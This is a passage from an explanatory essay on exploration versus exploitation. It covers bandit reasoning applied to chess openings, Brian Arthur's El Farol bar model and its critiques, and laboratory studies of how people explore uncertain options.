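Researchers call this second kind logical uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. It is hard to fit into standard probability theory, because someone whose probabilities were fully consistent would already know every logical consequence of her beliefs, including the value of every chess position. People still assign probabilities in practice, and Tuisov (2026) points out in *Search as Computation Allocation* that probabilities can describe what a limited reasoner knows without implying that the problem itself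 is random. So a player can sensibly give a move a 60 per cent chance of being good, and much of the arithmetic above still works.

Practice lets a player learn about a new option without using up a real game. Suppose the player whose familiar defence wins 60 per cent of the time has one game left and can first play a practice game with the new defence that is as informative as a real one. Half the time she wins the practice game, which raises her chance of winning with the new defence to 2/3, so she switches and gains 0.067. Otherwise she stays with the familiar defence and loses nothing. The practice game is worth 0.033 wins, minus the value of the time it takes. A chess player with one game left may have good reason to analyse a new move first, whereas a gambler with one turn left should never explore, because he can learn only by using that turn.

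*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) studies the choice between a known option and one whose success rate could be anything. If the known option succeeds at rate λ and each practice run reduces the payoff by c, the best plan never uses more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 runs, whereas a bandit rule has no such limit. For a known defence that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, with each run reducing the payoff by 0.01 wins, the maximum is 21 runs.

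Hay and colleagues also noted that simulating a bad option takes no more effort than simulating a good one, whereas a bad move in a real game loses points. Someone who is only calculating should therefore examine unpromising moves more than a bandit rule would suggest. Yet many programs choose what to calculate next by treating each position as a bandit problem, as *Learning to Play* (2026) describes. Hay and colleagues designed rules specifically for calculation, and these beat the upper confidence bound in tests that included Go.

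Scully and Terenin give an example about boxes with hidden rewards that also fits opening preparation in chess. A player has a line worth 10 and two ideas she could check at home, each of which would take time worth 1. The first idea has an even chance of being worth 14, and the second has a one in five chance of being worth 18. Either is worthless if it fails. Although the ideas are worth only 7 and 3.6 on average, less than the line she has, she should check the second, stop if it works, and check the first if it doesn't. This brings her 11.4 on average after subtracting the value of her time, compared with 11.3 if she checks them in the other order and 10 if she checks neither. The long shot is worth trying because she loses only the time spent checking it if it fails.

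So a player who can analyse has less reason to experiment in games that count. She still has some reason to, because analysis can show that a position is equal but not whether she will play it well or how her opponents will react. She has to play some games to learn that. Thinking at the board also uses up time on her clock.

### Opponents who respond

A slot machine pays at the same rate whether or not the gambler has played it before, but an opponent can prepare for a line that a player always chooses. Suppose a player has two lines, each of which scores 60 per cent if her opponent has not prepared for it and 40 per cent if he has, and he has time to prepare for only one. If she always plays the same line, he will prepare for it and she will score 40 per cent. If she flips a coin to choose, she will score 50 per cent on average.

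Her coin flip teaches her nothing, so it is not exploration in the sense used here, but it would look the same in a database. *CoupVisor* (2026), a study of strategy in the bluffing game Coup, treats this need to be unpredictable as decisive in games against an opponent. Bandit rules for such situations choose partly at random, because an opponent who can predict a choice can make it fail. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) makes no statistical assumptions about the payoffs, so its results hold even if an opponent sets them.

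Opponents therefore give a player an extra reason to vary, but they also make each trial less informative. She may overrate a new line if she won with it partly through surprise, an advantage that disappears once people have seen the game. Her opponent also helps to decide which opening they reach. Most players reach their favourite opening in only about 10 to 30 per cent of their games, according to *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022), although this must be partly their own choice. If a defence comes up in a fifth of her games, a season of fifty games gives her only ten in which to try it and use what she learns.

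### Other people's trials

In a bandit problem, the gambler sees only the payoffs of her own choices, whereas a chess player can look up how a line turned out for other people.

Learning from someone else's trial can reverse the answer in the small example. With four games left, the player should try the new defence, which is worth 2.433 against 2.4 for the familiar one. Suppose someone else will play the new defence in the next round, and she can learn as much from that game as from her own. If she plays the familiar defence in that round, she expects 0.6 from her game. Her remaining three games are then worth 2.067 if the other player won and 1.8 if the other player lost, or 1.933 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 2.533, so she should let the other player try the new defence first.

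If everyone reasons this way, nobody tries the new defence. The calculation also assumes that another person's result is as useful to her as her own, which is doubtful if that person is much stronger or prefers a different kind of position. A later section covers experiments on how much people learn from watching others.

### More options than games

The upper confidence bound rule starts by trying every option once. A chess player can do this when choosing between two defences, but Shannon estimated that there are roughly a billion ways to play three pairs of moves. A player who plays a few thousand serious games in her life can try hardly any of them.

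Most of these lines are also bad, so she shouldn't treat every success rate as equally likely. Suppose she expects a line to succeed a third of the time, as she would if she had started with all rates equally likely and then seen it fail once. Its index in Weber's table is 0.50, so she shouldn't try it if she already has a defence that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A line picked at random from the legal moves would usually be much worse than this one.

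On the other hand, lines resemble one another, so a game with one can teach her something about hundreds of others. That makes a trial more valuable than in the standard bandit problem, but because the options aren't independent, Gittins's method no longer guarantees the best choice. She also has to decide which few lines to consider, and the rules above don't help with this because they start from a complete list of options.

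## Arthur: acting on a working hypothesis until it fails

The bandit rules in the previous section assume that a person has a list of options, each with a success rate she can learn. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, the economist Brian Arthur (1994) considered problems too complicated or too vague for that. He argued that people facing such problems form several guesses about how the situation works, act on the one that has done best so far, and replace it once it has failed often enough. He called this inductive reasoning, as distinct from deductive reasoning, which derives a conclusion by logic from clear premises.

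### Why deduction runs out

Arthur gave two reasons why people cannot rely on deduction. One is that their ability to calculate is limited, as Simon had also stressed. A person can work out perfect play in tic-tac-toe, but not in checkers, and certainly not in chess or Go.

The other reason is that when the outcome depends on other people, even someone who could calculate without limit can't be sure that they will behave with perfect rationality, so she has to guess what they will do. They are guessing about her as well, so she also has to form beliefs about their beliefs. Logic needs premises, and these guesses give her none that everyone shares.

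The main difficulty in chess is calculation. Other problems require hardly any calculation, but a person still cannot deduce the answer because it depends on how everyone else guesses.

### Keeping several guesses in mind

Arthur took his account of what people do instead from psychology and ran no experiment of his own. People are only moderately good at logic but very good at recognising patterns. In a complicated situation they use patterns to build simple, temporary models, reason a few steps ahead from them, and act. The results strengthen or weaken their belief in each model. He added that people tend to hold many hypotheses and act on the most plausible one, citing work by Julian Feldman from 1962.

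Arthur used chess as an example. A player studies the board, recalls her opponent's past games, and forms ideas about what he is doing. She may think that he is playing a Caro-Kann Defence, that the position resembles a game from 1936, or that he is trying to build up his pawns in the centre. She works out what might follow over the next several moves, keeps the ideas that remain plausible, and replaces the others. Some of these ideas involve more guessing than others. Anyone who knows the openings can recognise a Caro-Kann from the board, but the player has to guess the opponent's plan for his pawns, and his later moves can support or contradict her guess.

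On this account, a person keeps a hypothesis because it has worked, though she cannot know whether it is correct. She discards it only after it has built up a record of failure. Arthur called this delay hysteresis, a term for cases where something's present state depends on its history as well as on current conditions.

The delay in switching grows with the usual rule's past success. Suppose someone uses one of two forecasting rules and compares their average errors. Over the past 50 weeks her usual rule has missed by 20 on average and the other by 22, so her usual rule is 100 points ahead in total. Then conditions change, and the other rule begins to miss by 10 less than her usual rule each week. It takes ten weeks to draw level. With only five weeks of records, it would have taken one. At first she can't tell whether conditions have changed or her usual rule has had bad luck, so a slow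 response is not necessarily a mistake.

### The bar

Arthur built a model to show how such reasoning might work among many people. He based it on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that offered Irish music on Thursday nights. Each week 100 people decide whether to go, without consulting one another and knowing only how many came in past weeks. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come, so a person goes if she expects fewer than 60 and stays home if she expects more.

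No forecast can be right if everyone shares it. If all 100 people expect a quiet evening, they all go and the bar is packed. If they all expect a crowd, nobody goes and the bar is empty. People therefore have to differ in what they expect.

In the model, each person has a private set of predictors, which are rules that forecast the next attendance from past attendance. She acts on whichever has been most accurate so far. Once she learns how many people came, she updates the accuracy record of every predictor in her set, including those she did not use.

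Arthur gave an example in which recent attendance was 44, 78, 56, 15, 23, 67, 84, 34, 45, 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. The table applies his sample predictors to these numbers. The constant forecast of 67 comes from a preprint of the paper and was left out of the published version. Arthur didn't say how to measure accuracy, so the table uses the average size of the error over the last five weeks. He gave 49 for the four-week average and 29 for the trend, but the correct figures are 38 and about 27.

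| Predictor | Average error, last five weeks | Forecast for next week | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last four weeks | 18.2 | 38 | Go |
| Mirror image of last week around 50 | 21.2 | 65 | Stay at home |
| Same as two weeks ago | 21.2 | 22 | Go |
| Trend over the last eight weeks | 21.5 | 27 | Go |
| Always 67 | 24.8 | 67 | Stay at home |
| Same as last week | 26.0 | 35 | Go |
| Same as five weeks ago | 26.0 | 76 | Stay at home |

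Suppose each person holds three of these seven predictors, every combination is equally common, and people whose best two predictors tie split evenly between them. Everyone who holds the four-week average acts on it and goes. Counting the other combinations in the same way brings the total to 74 people, so the bar is too crowded.

One of the 74 people who went has three forecasting rules: the average of the last four weeks, a constant 67, and last week's number. She stays with the four-week average because its average error over six weeks is 21.2, against 21.8 for the constant 67, even though it has just missed by 36 and the constant by only 7. It now forecasts 47, so she goes again, along with 82 others. After this second crowded evening, the constant 67 has the lower average error, 21.0 against 23.3, so she switches to it and stays home in the third week. Across the whole group, changes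 in the rules' records and forecasts bring attendance down to 54.

The differences between people's sets of predictors matter. If all 100 people held all seven predictors, they would all act on the four-week average in the first week and go.

### What happened in the simulations

In his computer experiments, Arthur made many copies of several dozen predictors and gave each person a random set of them, for example 6, 12 or 23. Nothing after that was random, so the starting numbers and the sets determined everything that followed.

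Average attendance always converged to 60, although the number kept changing from week to week. Of the predictors in use, about 40 per cent forecast more than 60 and 60 per cent forecast fewer. The predictors themselves kept changing, which Arthur compared to a forest that keeps its outline while individual trees come and go. No regular cycle lasted. If several people expected a crowd because there had been one three weeks earlier, they stayed at home, and the crowd did not come.

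Arthur explained the average attendance by supposing that 70 per cent of the active predictors forecast more than 60 for a long time. Only 30 people would then come each week. Predictors with forecasts close to 30 would build up good records, people would switch to them, and attendance would rise. He thought a mathematical proof of this would be difficult. The argument needs some variety among the predictors, because if every predictor forecast fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week.

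Arthur's simulation differs slightly from his verbal argument, in which a person may discard a bad hypothesis and think of a new one. In the simulation, each person has a fixed set of predictors and stops using one only when another becomes more accurate. If all her predictors are bad, she acts on the least bad. A satisficer would instead look for something else once every option had fallen below her aspiration level.

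### Learning without trying

People in the bar model never explore. They always act on the predictor with the best record, and acting on a worse one would teach them nothing more, because they learn the attendance whether they go or stay at home. They can then work out how far off each of their predictors was. An unused predictor requires only the effort of keeping its record.

The player in the previous section had to give up something to play the new defence and learn more about it, so an unlucky start might end its use for good. New evidence about a predictor arrives every week, even when it is not in use, so one that starts badly can come back into use.

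Some real choices resemble the bar in that people can test hypotheses they aren't acting on. An investor can check any forecasting rule against published share prices, whether or not she traded on it. A chess player can use each of her opponent's moves to test all her guesses about his plan.

The model fits badly when people see only the result of what they chose. A diner does not learn what the meal at the other restaurant would have been like, and a doctor does not see how the patient would have done on the other drug. A chess player who suspects that her opponent plays endgames badly cannot test that guess without reaching an endgame.

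Even at the bar, the attendance record she gets without going is slightly wrong. Suppose exactly 59 people came and she stayed at home. Her records favour the predictors that would have sent her, but if she had gone, she would have been the 60th person and the bar would have been too full. Kets (2007) explains in *The Minority Game* that this error persists in a large crowd and systematically favours rules a person is not using.

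Her example comes from the Minority Game, a simplified version of the bar problem that Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced in 1997. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. With 101 players, a player on a losing side of 51 will credit any unused rules that pointed to the other side. But if they had switched, that side would have had 51 players and they would still have lost. Kets reports that simulated players settle into a stable and nearly even split when they allow for their own effect on the outcome, while the numbers on each side keep fluctuating when they ignore it.

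Arthur left open where new hypotheses come from, calling it a deep question in psychology. He suggested that modelers could give people obvious rules, generate new ones by computer search, or let people pick them up from one another. In the bar problem, a person can test a new rule against past attendance before acting on it, so trying one need not lead to a bad evening.

### Is an average of 60 impressive?

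Challet, Marsili and Ottino argued in *Shedding light on El Farol* that the average of 60 is a trivial result. If people draw their predictors at random from all possible ones, about 60 per cent of the forecasts will be below 60, because 60 of the 101 possible numbers are. An average of about 59 people will then go, even if nobody learns anything.

Arthur also claimed that the result does not depend on a balanced set of predictors, and that many of them could lean towards high forecasts. Challet and colleagues found some support for this in simulations where the bar had 60 seats and people following the rules would go half the time. Without learning, average attendance would be 60 only if the population was 120. With rules based on just the previous two weeks, average attendance stayed near 60 for a range of population sizes around 120. The range shrank when the rules used more weeks.

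The average is also a poor measure of how many people enjoy themselves. If 20 people come one week and 100 the next, the average is 60, but only 20 people had a good evening over the two weeks, when nearly 120 could have. Challet and colleagues therefore measured coordination by how far attendance strays from the number of seats. By that measure, people who learned did worse in some simulations than people who went at random with a fixed probability. Learners with similar rules tend to change their minds together, while random choices partly cancel out.

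In the Minority Game, fluctuations are largest when there are many players and their rules look back only a few rounds. Kets reports that the fluctuations shrink if players sometimes use a rule other than their best one, because they then react more slowly to recent results. This helps the group, although the players learn nothing from it. March's simulated organisation also benefited when its members learned slowly, but for a different reason.

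### Predictors that evolve

Arthur considered the objection that people might invent cleverer rules as they went along, instead of relying on his fixed sets of crude predictors. He wrote that he would be surprised if this changed his results in any qualitative way.

Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline tested this in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered* (1999). Each of their 100 simulated people had ten predictors, each of which calculated attendance as a constant plus a weighted sum of up to ten past attendances. Before each week's decision, a person made a slightly altered copy of each predictor, checked all twenty against the last twelve weeks, and kept the best ten. She repeated this ten times and then acted on the best predictor.

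Over 300 runs of 982 weeks, attendance averaged 56.3, not 60. In a typical run the weekly number had a standard deviation of 17.6, so it was often 15 or 20 away from the average. If 100 people each decided at random, with a 60 per cent chance of going, the standard deviation would be only 4.9. Fogel and colleagues found no regular cycles and no run that settled around 60. They concluded that people should be suspicious of models of limited reasoners that predict stable behaviour.

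Part of the disagreement is about what "converge" means. Arthur claimed that average attendance converges, and in the run he published, weekly attendance was still fluctuating after 100 weeks. In a later account, *The El Farol Bar Problem*, he says that he meant the bar as a toy problem to illustrate uncertainty in economics and was not looking for a solution. He still holds that attendance hovers around the comfortable level as long as forecasts are reasonably diverse. But an average of 56.3 over hundreds of weeks does not match his original result, so the kind of predictor matters more than he expected.

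Evolution may account for only part of the gap. Rand and Stonedahl ran a similar simulation in *The El Farol Bar Problem and Computational Effort* and got an average attendance of 56.5 with ten rounds of evolution a week. Without evolution, when each person kept a fixed set of ten predictors, the average was 57.7, which is already more than half of the way from 60 to 56.5. Like Fogel and colleagues, they used weighted sums of past attendance as predictors. Challet and colleagues pointed out that such sums are biased unless the weights add up to one, which could be one reason for the shortfall.

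Rand and Stonedahl also found that more rounds of evolution led to lower attendance and fewer people enjoying the bar. They suggested that predictors become more alike as people refine them on the same few weeks of data, but they had not yet checked this. If they are right, each person's extra effort to forecast well makes the outcome worse for the group.

### Does game theory already explain it?

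Arthur noted that the bar, treated as a pure game of prediction, has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In this equilibrium, everyone forecasts more than 60 people with a probability of 40 per cent and fewer with a probability of 60 per cent. This matches the split in his simulations, so one could argue that standard theory predicts the outcome without any psychology. Arthur replied that the equilibrium doesn't explain how people who reason in realistic ways would come close to it.

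Kets makes a similar point in *The Costs of Miscoordination*, her commentary on the paper. Classical game theory assumes that people will coordinate on an equilibrium, because otherwise at least one of them could gain by doing something else. But it is far from clear that they will reach one, even when they face the same choice every Thursday. She adds that any stable pattern at the bar would require people to keep behaving differently from one another.

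There are also too many equilibria for people to know which one to aim at. With ten people and room for six, there are 210 ways to choose who goes. Each is an equilibrium if going is better than staying at home when at most six people go and worse when more do.

Böhm (2015), in *The El Farol Problem Revisited*, objected that Arthur's bargoers fail because they consider the wrong kind of rule. If everyone forecasts the attendance at which going out is as good as staying at home, nobody minds which they do. Any number might then come, and the forecast will be almost exactly right if the right number does. An accurate shared forecast can therefore exist, but it gives people no reason to divide in the right proportion, and they would all have to adopt the same rule without talking to one another.

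### People at the bar

In *Exploration vs Exploitation, Impulse Balance Equilibrium, and a Specification Test*, Kirman, Laisney and Pezanis-Christou (2018) had 240 students play the bar game for money. They played in 24 groups of ten for 150 rounds, and the bar had room for six. Average entry ranged from 5.9 to 6.8 people across the groups. In 16 groups, it was consistent with an equilibrium in which everyone enters at random with the same probability. Most of the other groups entered too rarely, usually when the payoffs were high.

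Kirman and colleagues also tested a model in which people give up some payoff to stay informed about the option that looks worse. When the model allowed members of a group to differ in how often they entered, the data contradicted it in 17 of the 24 groups. The students had little reason to explore this way, because after every round they learned how many had stayed out, whether or not they had entered themselves.

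Individuals can behave very differently from one another even when the group average is close to equilibrium. Kets reviewed experiments on the Minority Game and similar choices, such as entering a market or picking one of two roads. The groups quickly reached the predicted averages, but in most experiments the number of people choosing each option kept fluctuating, in ways that did not fit everyone choosing at random with the same probability. In one road experiment, some drivers switched roads after a jam, while others stayed because they expected everyone else to switch. Arthur's argument requires this variety of hypotheses, since each rule makes sense only if other people follow the opposite one. But the researchers could not identify a rule for 42 per cent of the participants, so it is unclear whether those people were acting on hypotheses.

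## How people explore in laboratory experiments

The bar game gave the students little reason to explore, so psychologists who study exploration use bandit problems instead. When a person picks the option that looks worse, the psychologists want to know whether her exploration is directed, meaning she chose the option because she knows less about it, or random.

In an ordinary bandit problem, it is hard to tell whether people explore by choosing at random or by seeking information. They play a slot machine more often when it pays well, so they end up knowing most about the machine that looks best. Anyone who picks a worse-looking machine is usually picking a less known one too.

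### The Horizon Task

The psychologist Robert Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling what people know before they choose. They introduced their method, the Horizon Task, in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014). A person plays a series of short games, each with two slot machines. Each machine pays between 1 and 100 points a play, and its payouts vary around an average that is fixed within a game, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The two averages differ by 4 to 30 points and change with each game, so the person has to learn them again.

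For the first four plays of a game, the computer tells the participant which of two machines to play. In some games she plays each machine twice. In others she plays one machine once and the other three times, so she knows less about the machine she played once. She then makes either one or six free choices, and she knows in advance how many.

Researchers compare a player's first free choice in games with one free choice and games with six. Until she makes that choice, the two kinds of game differ only in how many choices she has left. A player with only one free choice has no reason to explore, so researchers use these games to measure how much she likes or dislikes the less known machine for its own sake, and how erratic her choices are when she isn't exploring. They measure her exploration as the change in her behaviour when she has six free choices.

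Suppose the left machine has paid 54 in its only play, and the right machine has paid 57, 60 and 63, an average of 60. Feng and colleagues, who analysed two sets of data from the task, describe a person's choices with a formula. Leaving out any preference for one side of the screen, the chance that she picks the less known machine is

1/(1 + e^(−(d + b)/s)),

where d is how many more points the less known machine has paid on average, which is −6 here. The information bonus b is the number of points she would give up to learn more, s measures how noisy her choices are, and e is about 2.718. If she has one free choice, a bonus of 0 and noise of 6, she picks the left machine 27 per cent of the time.

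If she picks the less known machine more often when she has six free choices, the cause could be either a bonus or more noise. Researchers can separate the two explanations with a second game in which the less known machine looks better by 6 points instead of worse. The table shows how often she would pick the less known machine if, with six free choices, she had a bonus of 6 points, twice as much noise, or both.

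| Less known machine | One free choice | Six: bonus only | Six: more noise only | Six: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks 6 points worse | 27% | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| Looks 6 points better | 73% | 88% | 62% | 73% |

A bonus makes her pick the less known machine more often in both games, while noise moves both percentages towards 50. Games in which she has played each machine twice measure noise more cleanly, because neither machine offers more information, so no bonus applies. If she picks the lower-paying machine more often when she has six choices, her choices have become more random.

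### How choices change with the horizon

Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, gave the task to 82 students. When the students knew the same amount about both machines, they picked the one that had paid less 28.8 per cent of the time when they had one free choice and 35.5 per cent when they had six. When they knew less about one machine, they picked it 51.5 per cent of the time with one choice and 54.9 per cent with six, but this difference was not statistically significant.

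The longer horizon therefore explains only a small part of the noise. Students with one choice left gained nothing by picking the lower-paying machine, yet they did so in more than a quarter of games. In the equal-information games, the machine that has paid more is the best first choice even when six choices remain, because students would learn equally much from either machine. Random exploration is a substitute for working out the value of information, and it takes less mental effort.

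Exploration levels off as the horizon grows. Warren, Wilson and colleagues (2017) added games with eleven free choices in *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*. Their 22 participants picked the lower-paying machine 33 per cent of the time with one free choice, 39 per cent with six and 38 per cent with eleven.

The evidence for directed exploration is stronger in some studies than in others. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) found that both kinds of exploration clearly increased among 65 people, who picked the less known machine more often.

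### Why choices become noisier

Feng and colleagues asked how a person's decision process changes when their choices become more random. In their model, evidence for one machine or the other adds up over a fraction of a second, with some random jitter, and the person chooses when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. Choices can become more random in two ways. Past payouts may have less influence on the total, or the limits may move closer together, so that jitter determines the choice more often.

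Both changes affect which machine she picks in the same way, but a weaker pull makes her slower, while closer limits make her faster. Feng and colleagues fitted the model to the choices and response times of 46 people. They found that the pull of the payouts was about 65 per cent as strong with six free choices as with one, while the distance to the limits fell only to 93 per cent. Random exploration therefore seems to come mainly from giving less weight to past payouts, and hardly at all from hasty decisions.

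This account is incomplete. Under the model's approximation, the two changes together would make choices about 1.7 times as noisy, but people's choices became slightly more than twice as noisy. Response times also cannot show whether the payouts register more weakly in the brain or the jitter grows. The explanation may also depend on age, since *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* attributes older adults' lower random exploration to the distance between the limits.

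Apparent noise may also have a cause that the researchers have missed. For example, a person might always avoid a machine whose latest payout was low, and a formula that uses only averages would count this as randomness. Wang and Wilson tested for this by showing people the same game twice, several minutes apart, without telling them it was a repeat. If a person's apparent noise comes entirely from a fixed reaction to the payouts, she will make the same choice both times. If it is pure chance and she picks the lower-paying machine 30 per cent of the time, her two choices will differ in 42 per cent of such pairs (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

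The participants fell between these extremes. Wang and Wilson estimated that at least 14 per cent of the variability came from reactions to what was on the screen. Up to 86 per cent may be random, but that figure also includes causes unrelated to the screen, such as a passing mood. Both parts grew in proportion when people had more choices left to make.

### One process or two

Directed and random exploration seem to respond to different things. In *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to choose between machines labelled safe or risky. Within a block of choices, a safe machine always paid the same amount, while a risky one varied. People leaned towards a risky machine over a safe one, as directed exploration predicts. Their choices depended less on which machine paid better when both were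 risky than when both were safe. This second effect matched earlier experiments but was not quite statistically significant in such a small group.

Tomov and colleagues then compared four rules as descriptions of these choices. The first favored options with higher rewards and ignored uncertainty. The second added a bonus for uncertainty, as the upper confidence bound rule does. The third was Thompson sampling, in which choices become more random when the person is less sure of the options' values. The fourth combined the other three and described the choices best, while the first did worst. In simulations the combined rule also earned the most reward, so people may have good reason to mix the two kinds of exploration.

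Researchers have also changed directed or random exploration without changing the other. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* reports that magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected directed but not random exploration. Warren and colleagues found the opposite with atomoxetine, a drug for attention deficit disorder that raises norepinephrine levels in the brain. The drug left the information bonus unchanged but reduced the growth in noise at longer horizons. They had expected it to increase random exploration, so the result supports the distinction between the two kinds of exploration more than it supports their theory of why noise varies.

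### Cheap shortcuts

Even a rough bonus for uncertainty requires a person to keep track of how much she knows about every option. Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, looked for two simpler methods. One is to give a bonus only to options she has never tried. The other is to occasionally ignore everything she knows and pick at random, as in the epsilon-greedy rule.

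In one experiment, 60 people picked apples from trees and tried to get large ones. Before choosing, they saw up to three apples from each tree. One kind of tree showed three apples, another showed one, a third showed one small apple and had small apples on average, and a fourth showed none. Three of the four kinds appeared on each screen, and people could then pick either one apple or six.

Each method of exploring produces a different pattern of choices. A person who gives a bonus to anything new will favour the tree with no apples on display. A person who sometimes ignores what she knows will occasionally choose the poor tree, which most other methods would avoid, and will be less likely to repeat her choice when she sees the same screen again.

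Dubois and colleagues found signs of both shortcuts. With six apples to pick, people chose the unseen tree more often on their first pick than when they had only one, and they also chose the poor tree more often, though that increase only just reached statistical significance. They got smaller apples on the first pick, but a better average over all six. Better evidence for the random shortcut comes from propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of norepinephrine. People who took it chose the poor tree less often and repeated their choices more consistently. Dubois and colleagues concluded that people use the shortcuts in addition to more demanding strategies.

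Choosing an option because it is new can look like choosing it in order to learn. *The Effect of Reward Magnitude on Different Types of Exploration* (Shimomura and Morita, 2024) describes a task that separates novelty from uncertainty. Each option is a picture whose chance of paying out changes from one block of choices to the next, so a picture someone has seen many times can be as uncertain as a new one. In an earlier experiment of this kind, people increasingly avoided uncertain options as the end of a block approached and they had fewer choices left in which to use what they learned, but they were still drawn to new options throughout.

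### When people know too little

The upper confidence bound rule always favours uncertain options. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy (2026) suspected that people would do this only up to a point, because their memory and attention are limited.

In one experiment, people earned nothing while they explored, so the wish for an immediate reward could not interfere. A simulated room held four tables, each with two decks of cards. The cards came in two colours, and the 194 participants had to learn which deck on each table held more cards of one colour. On each turn they chose between two of the tables and turned over one card. At an unpredictable point after the first ten cards, they were tested and earned 25 cents for each table they got right.

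Abir and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a table. The optimal method is to pick the table whose next card should reduce uncertainty most, which requires a person to imagine every card she might see. A simpler method is to pick the table she is most uncertain about. The simplest is to pick the table from which she has seen the fewest cards. Picking the most uncertain table predicted people's choices best. Picking the table with the fewest cards seen predicted them badly, because people kept returning to tables with two similar decks, which were still hard to tell apart after many cards.

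On most turns, people followed the uncertainty rule and chose the table they knew less about. When they knew very little about either table, they chose the one they knew better, even though they would have learned more from a card at the other. This happened on about a fifth of turns. The switch came at the point where an ideal reasoner, equally uncertain about both tables, would be about 66 per cent sure which deck was which at each table, compared with 50 per cent for a blind guess.

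Abir and colleagues attributed the reversal to the effort of choosing and learning. Comparing two sets of vague memories takes time, and people who took longer over their choices did better on the test. Staying with a better-known table may let people learn it well before starting on another. People who most favoured uncertainty in general were also the most likely to avoid it when they knew very little, so the reversal was not just a habit of poor learners.

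The explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not prove it. Among people with the same general tendency to seek uncertainty, those who avoided it more at high levels did worse on the test. Abir and colleagues could not directly measure whether avoiding uncertainty saved time, so they relied on a similar habit, repeating the previous choice, which did make people faster. They ruled out confusion as the cause, because when people had not seen either table for a while, their choices became more random but did not shift towards the better-known table.

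In the card task, the limits on people's memory seem to have produced a consistent strategy as well as errors. By contrast, Shimomura and Morita cite an experiment in which people with more to remember explored less deliberately and more at random.

### Exploring options but not strategies

People often stick with what they know when something better is available. Cohen and Teodorescu (2021), in *On the Effect of Practice on Exploration and Exploitation of Options*, mention a London Underground strike that forced commuters to try other routes, and their choice of route improved afterward. But a person can keep trying new options and still follow the same poor strategy, like someone who orders a different dish every day but eats only fast food.

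Cohen and Teodorescu built a game to separate the two. The player sees a grid of 144 blank keys and presses one at a time. With nine out of ten keys, she loses 1 point on the first press and earns nothing afterwards. The rest are treasures, which earn her 6 points on the first press, but only 4 if she has pressed the same one once in her last three turns, 2 if twice and nothing if three times. If she leaves a treasure alone for three turns, it earns her 6 again.

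A player who finds four treasures and presses them in turn gets 6 points per press. In simulations of 150-turn games, this strategy averaged 4.3 points a turn, including the losses from searching. Stopping at two treasures and alternating between them gives 4 points per press, and averaged 3.44 a turn.

The 183 people in the first study fell far short of this. They had to discover the rules of payment for themselves. Those who played a first game of 75 turns for real money earned 0.42 points a turn in the second game of 150 turns. Those who had to use the first game as free practice earned 0.53, and those who could stop practising whenever they liked earned 0.26. In all three groups, more than 80 per cent of presses in the second game were on new keys. People found about twelve or thirteen treasures on average, three times as many as they needed, and went back to them on about a quarter of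 their turns or fewer.

In a second study, the computer forced people to press familiar keys on some of the practice turns. They then earned 1.04 points a turn in the real game, almost double the earlier result. Unforced practice had not helped, probably because people did what they would have done anyway.

Cohen and Teodorescu concluded that people explore strategies too little, even when they explore options too much. The results support this, but the constraint may have worked in a simpler way. A person who presses the same treasure key four times in a row gets 6, 4, 2 and 0, and may conclude that treasures run out. Forcing her to return to old keys could show her that they recover, without making her any more willing to experiment. Even after the constrained practice, people earned less than a quarter of what the best simulated strategy did.

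A chess player could make the same mistake by trying a new opening in every tournament. She would never learn what happens if she plays one opening for two years. She could repeatedly fall into the trap March describes, dropping each new option before she is good at it.

### Do some people explore more than others?

If exploration were a stable trait, a short test with slot machines might predict who tries new openings. Some studies link people's exploration to other traits. Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Levels of Directed Exploration and Reflective Thinking*, tested 416 people and found that those who checked their first intuitions did more directed exploration when they could use the information they gained.

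Such findings depend on whether the tests measure anything lasting, and Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) cast doubt on that in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*. They gave 175 people three bandit tasks twice, six weeks apart. On a reliability scale where 1 means that people keep exactly the same position relative to one another, the Horizon Task scored 0.30 for directed exploration and 0.11 for the change in noise. The other two tasks scored about 0.5. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues had found extra noise at the longer horizon more clearly than directed exploration, but in the second session of this study, the group as a whole no longer showed that extra noise.

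The Horizon Task does poorly partly because it measures exploration as the difference between games with six choices left and games with one, so errors in both add up. The difference can also mislead. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues found that people who preferred a small payment now to a larger one later showed less directed exploration, as theory predicts. But this was mainly because they favored the less known machine when they had one choice left, which made the increase at six choices look smaller.

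People also explored differently from one task to another. In Witte and colleagues' study, directed exploration in the Horizon Task correlated at only 0.12 and 0.17 with directed exploration in the other two tasks. In one of those, where the payouts of all four machines kept drifting, people tended to avoid uncertain options. By simplifying their models, Witte and colleagues found some exploration common to the three tasks, but it was closely related to working memory (the ability to hold and update information in mind) and unrelated to how adventurous people said they were.

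In *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion from a study of 678 people that used five tasks and four questionnaires. Among the 254 who returned a month later, those who had explored more in a task tended to do so again in that task. But how much people explored in one task was a poor predictor of how much they explored in another, and no model of a general tendency to explore fitted the data well.

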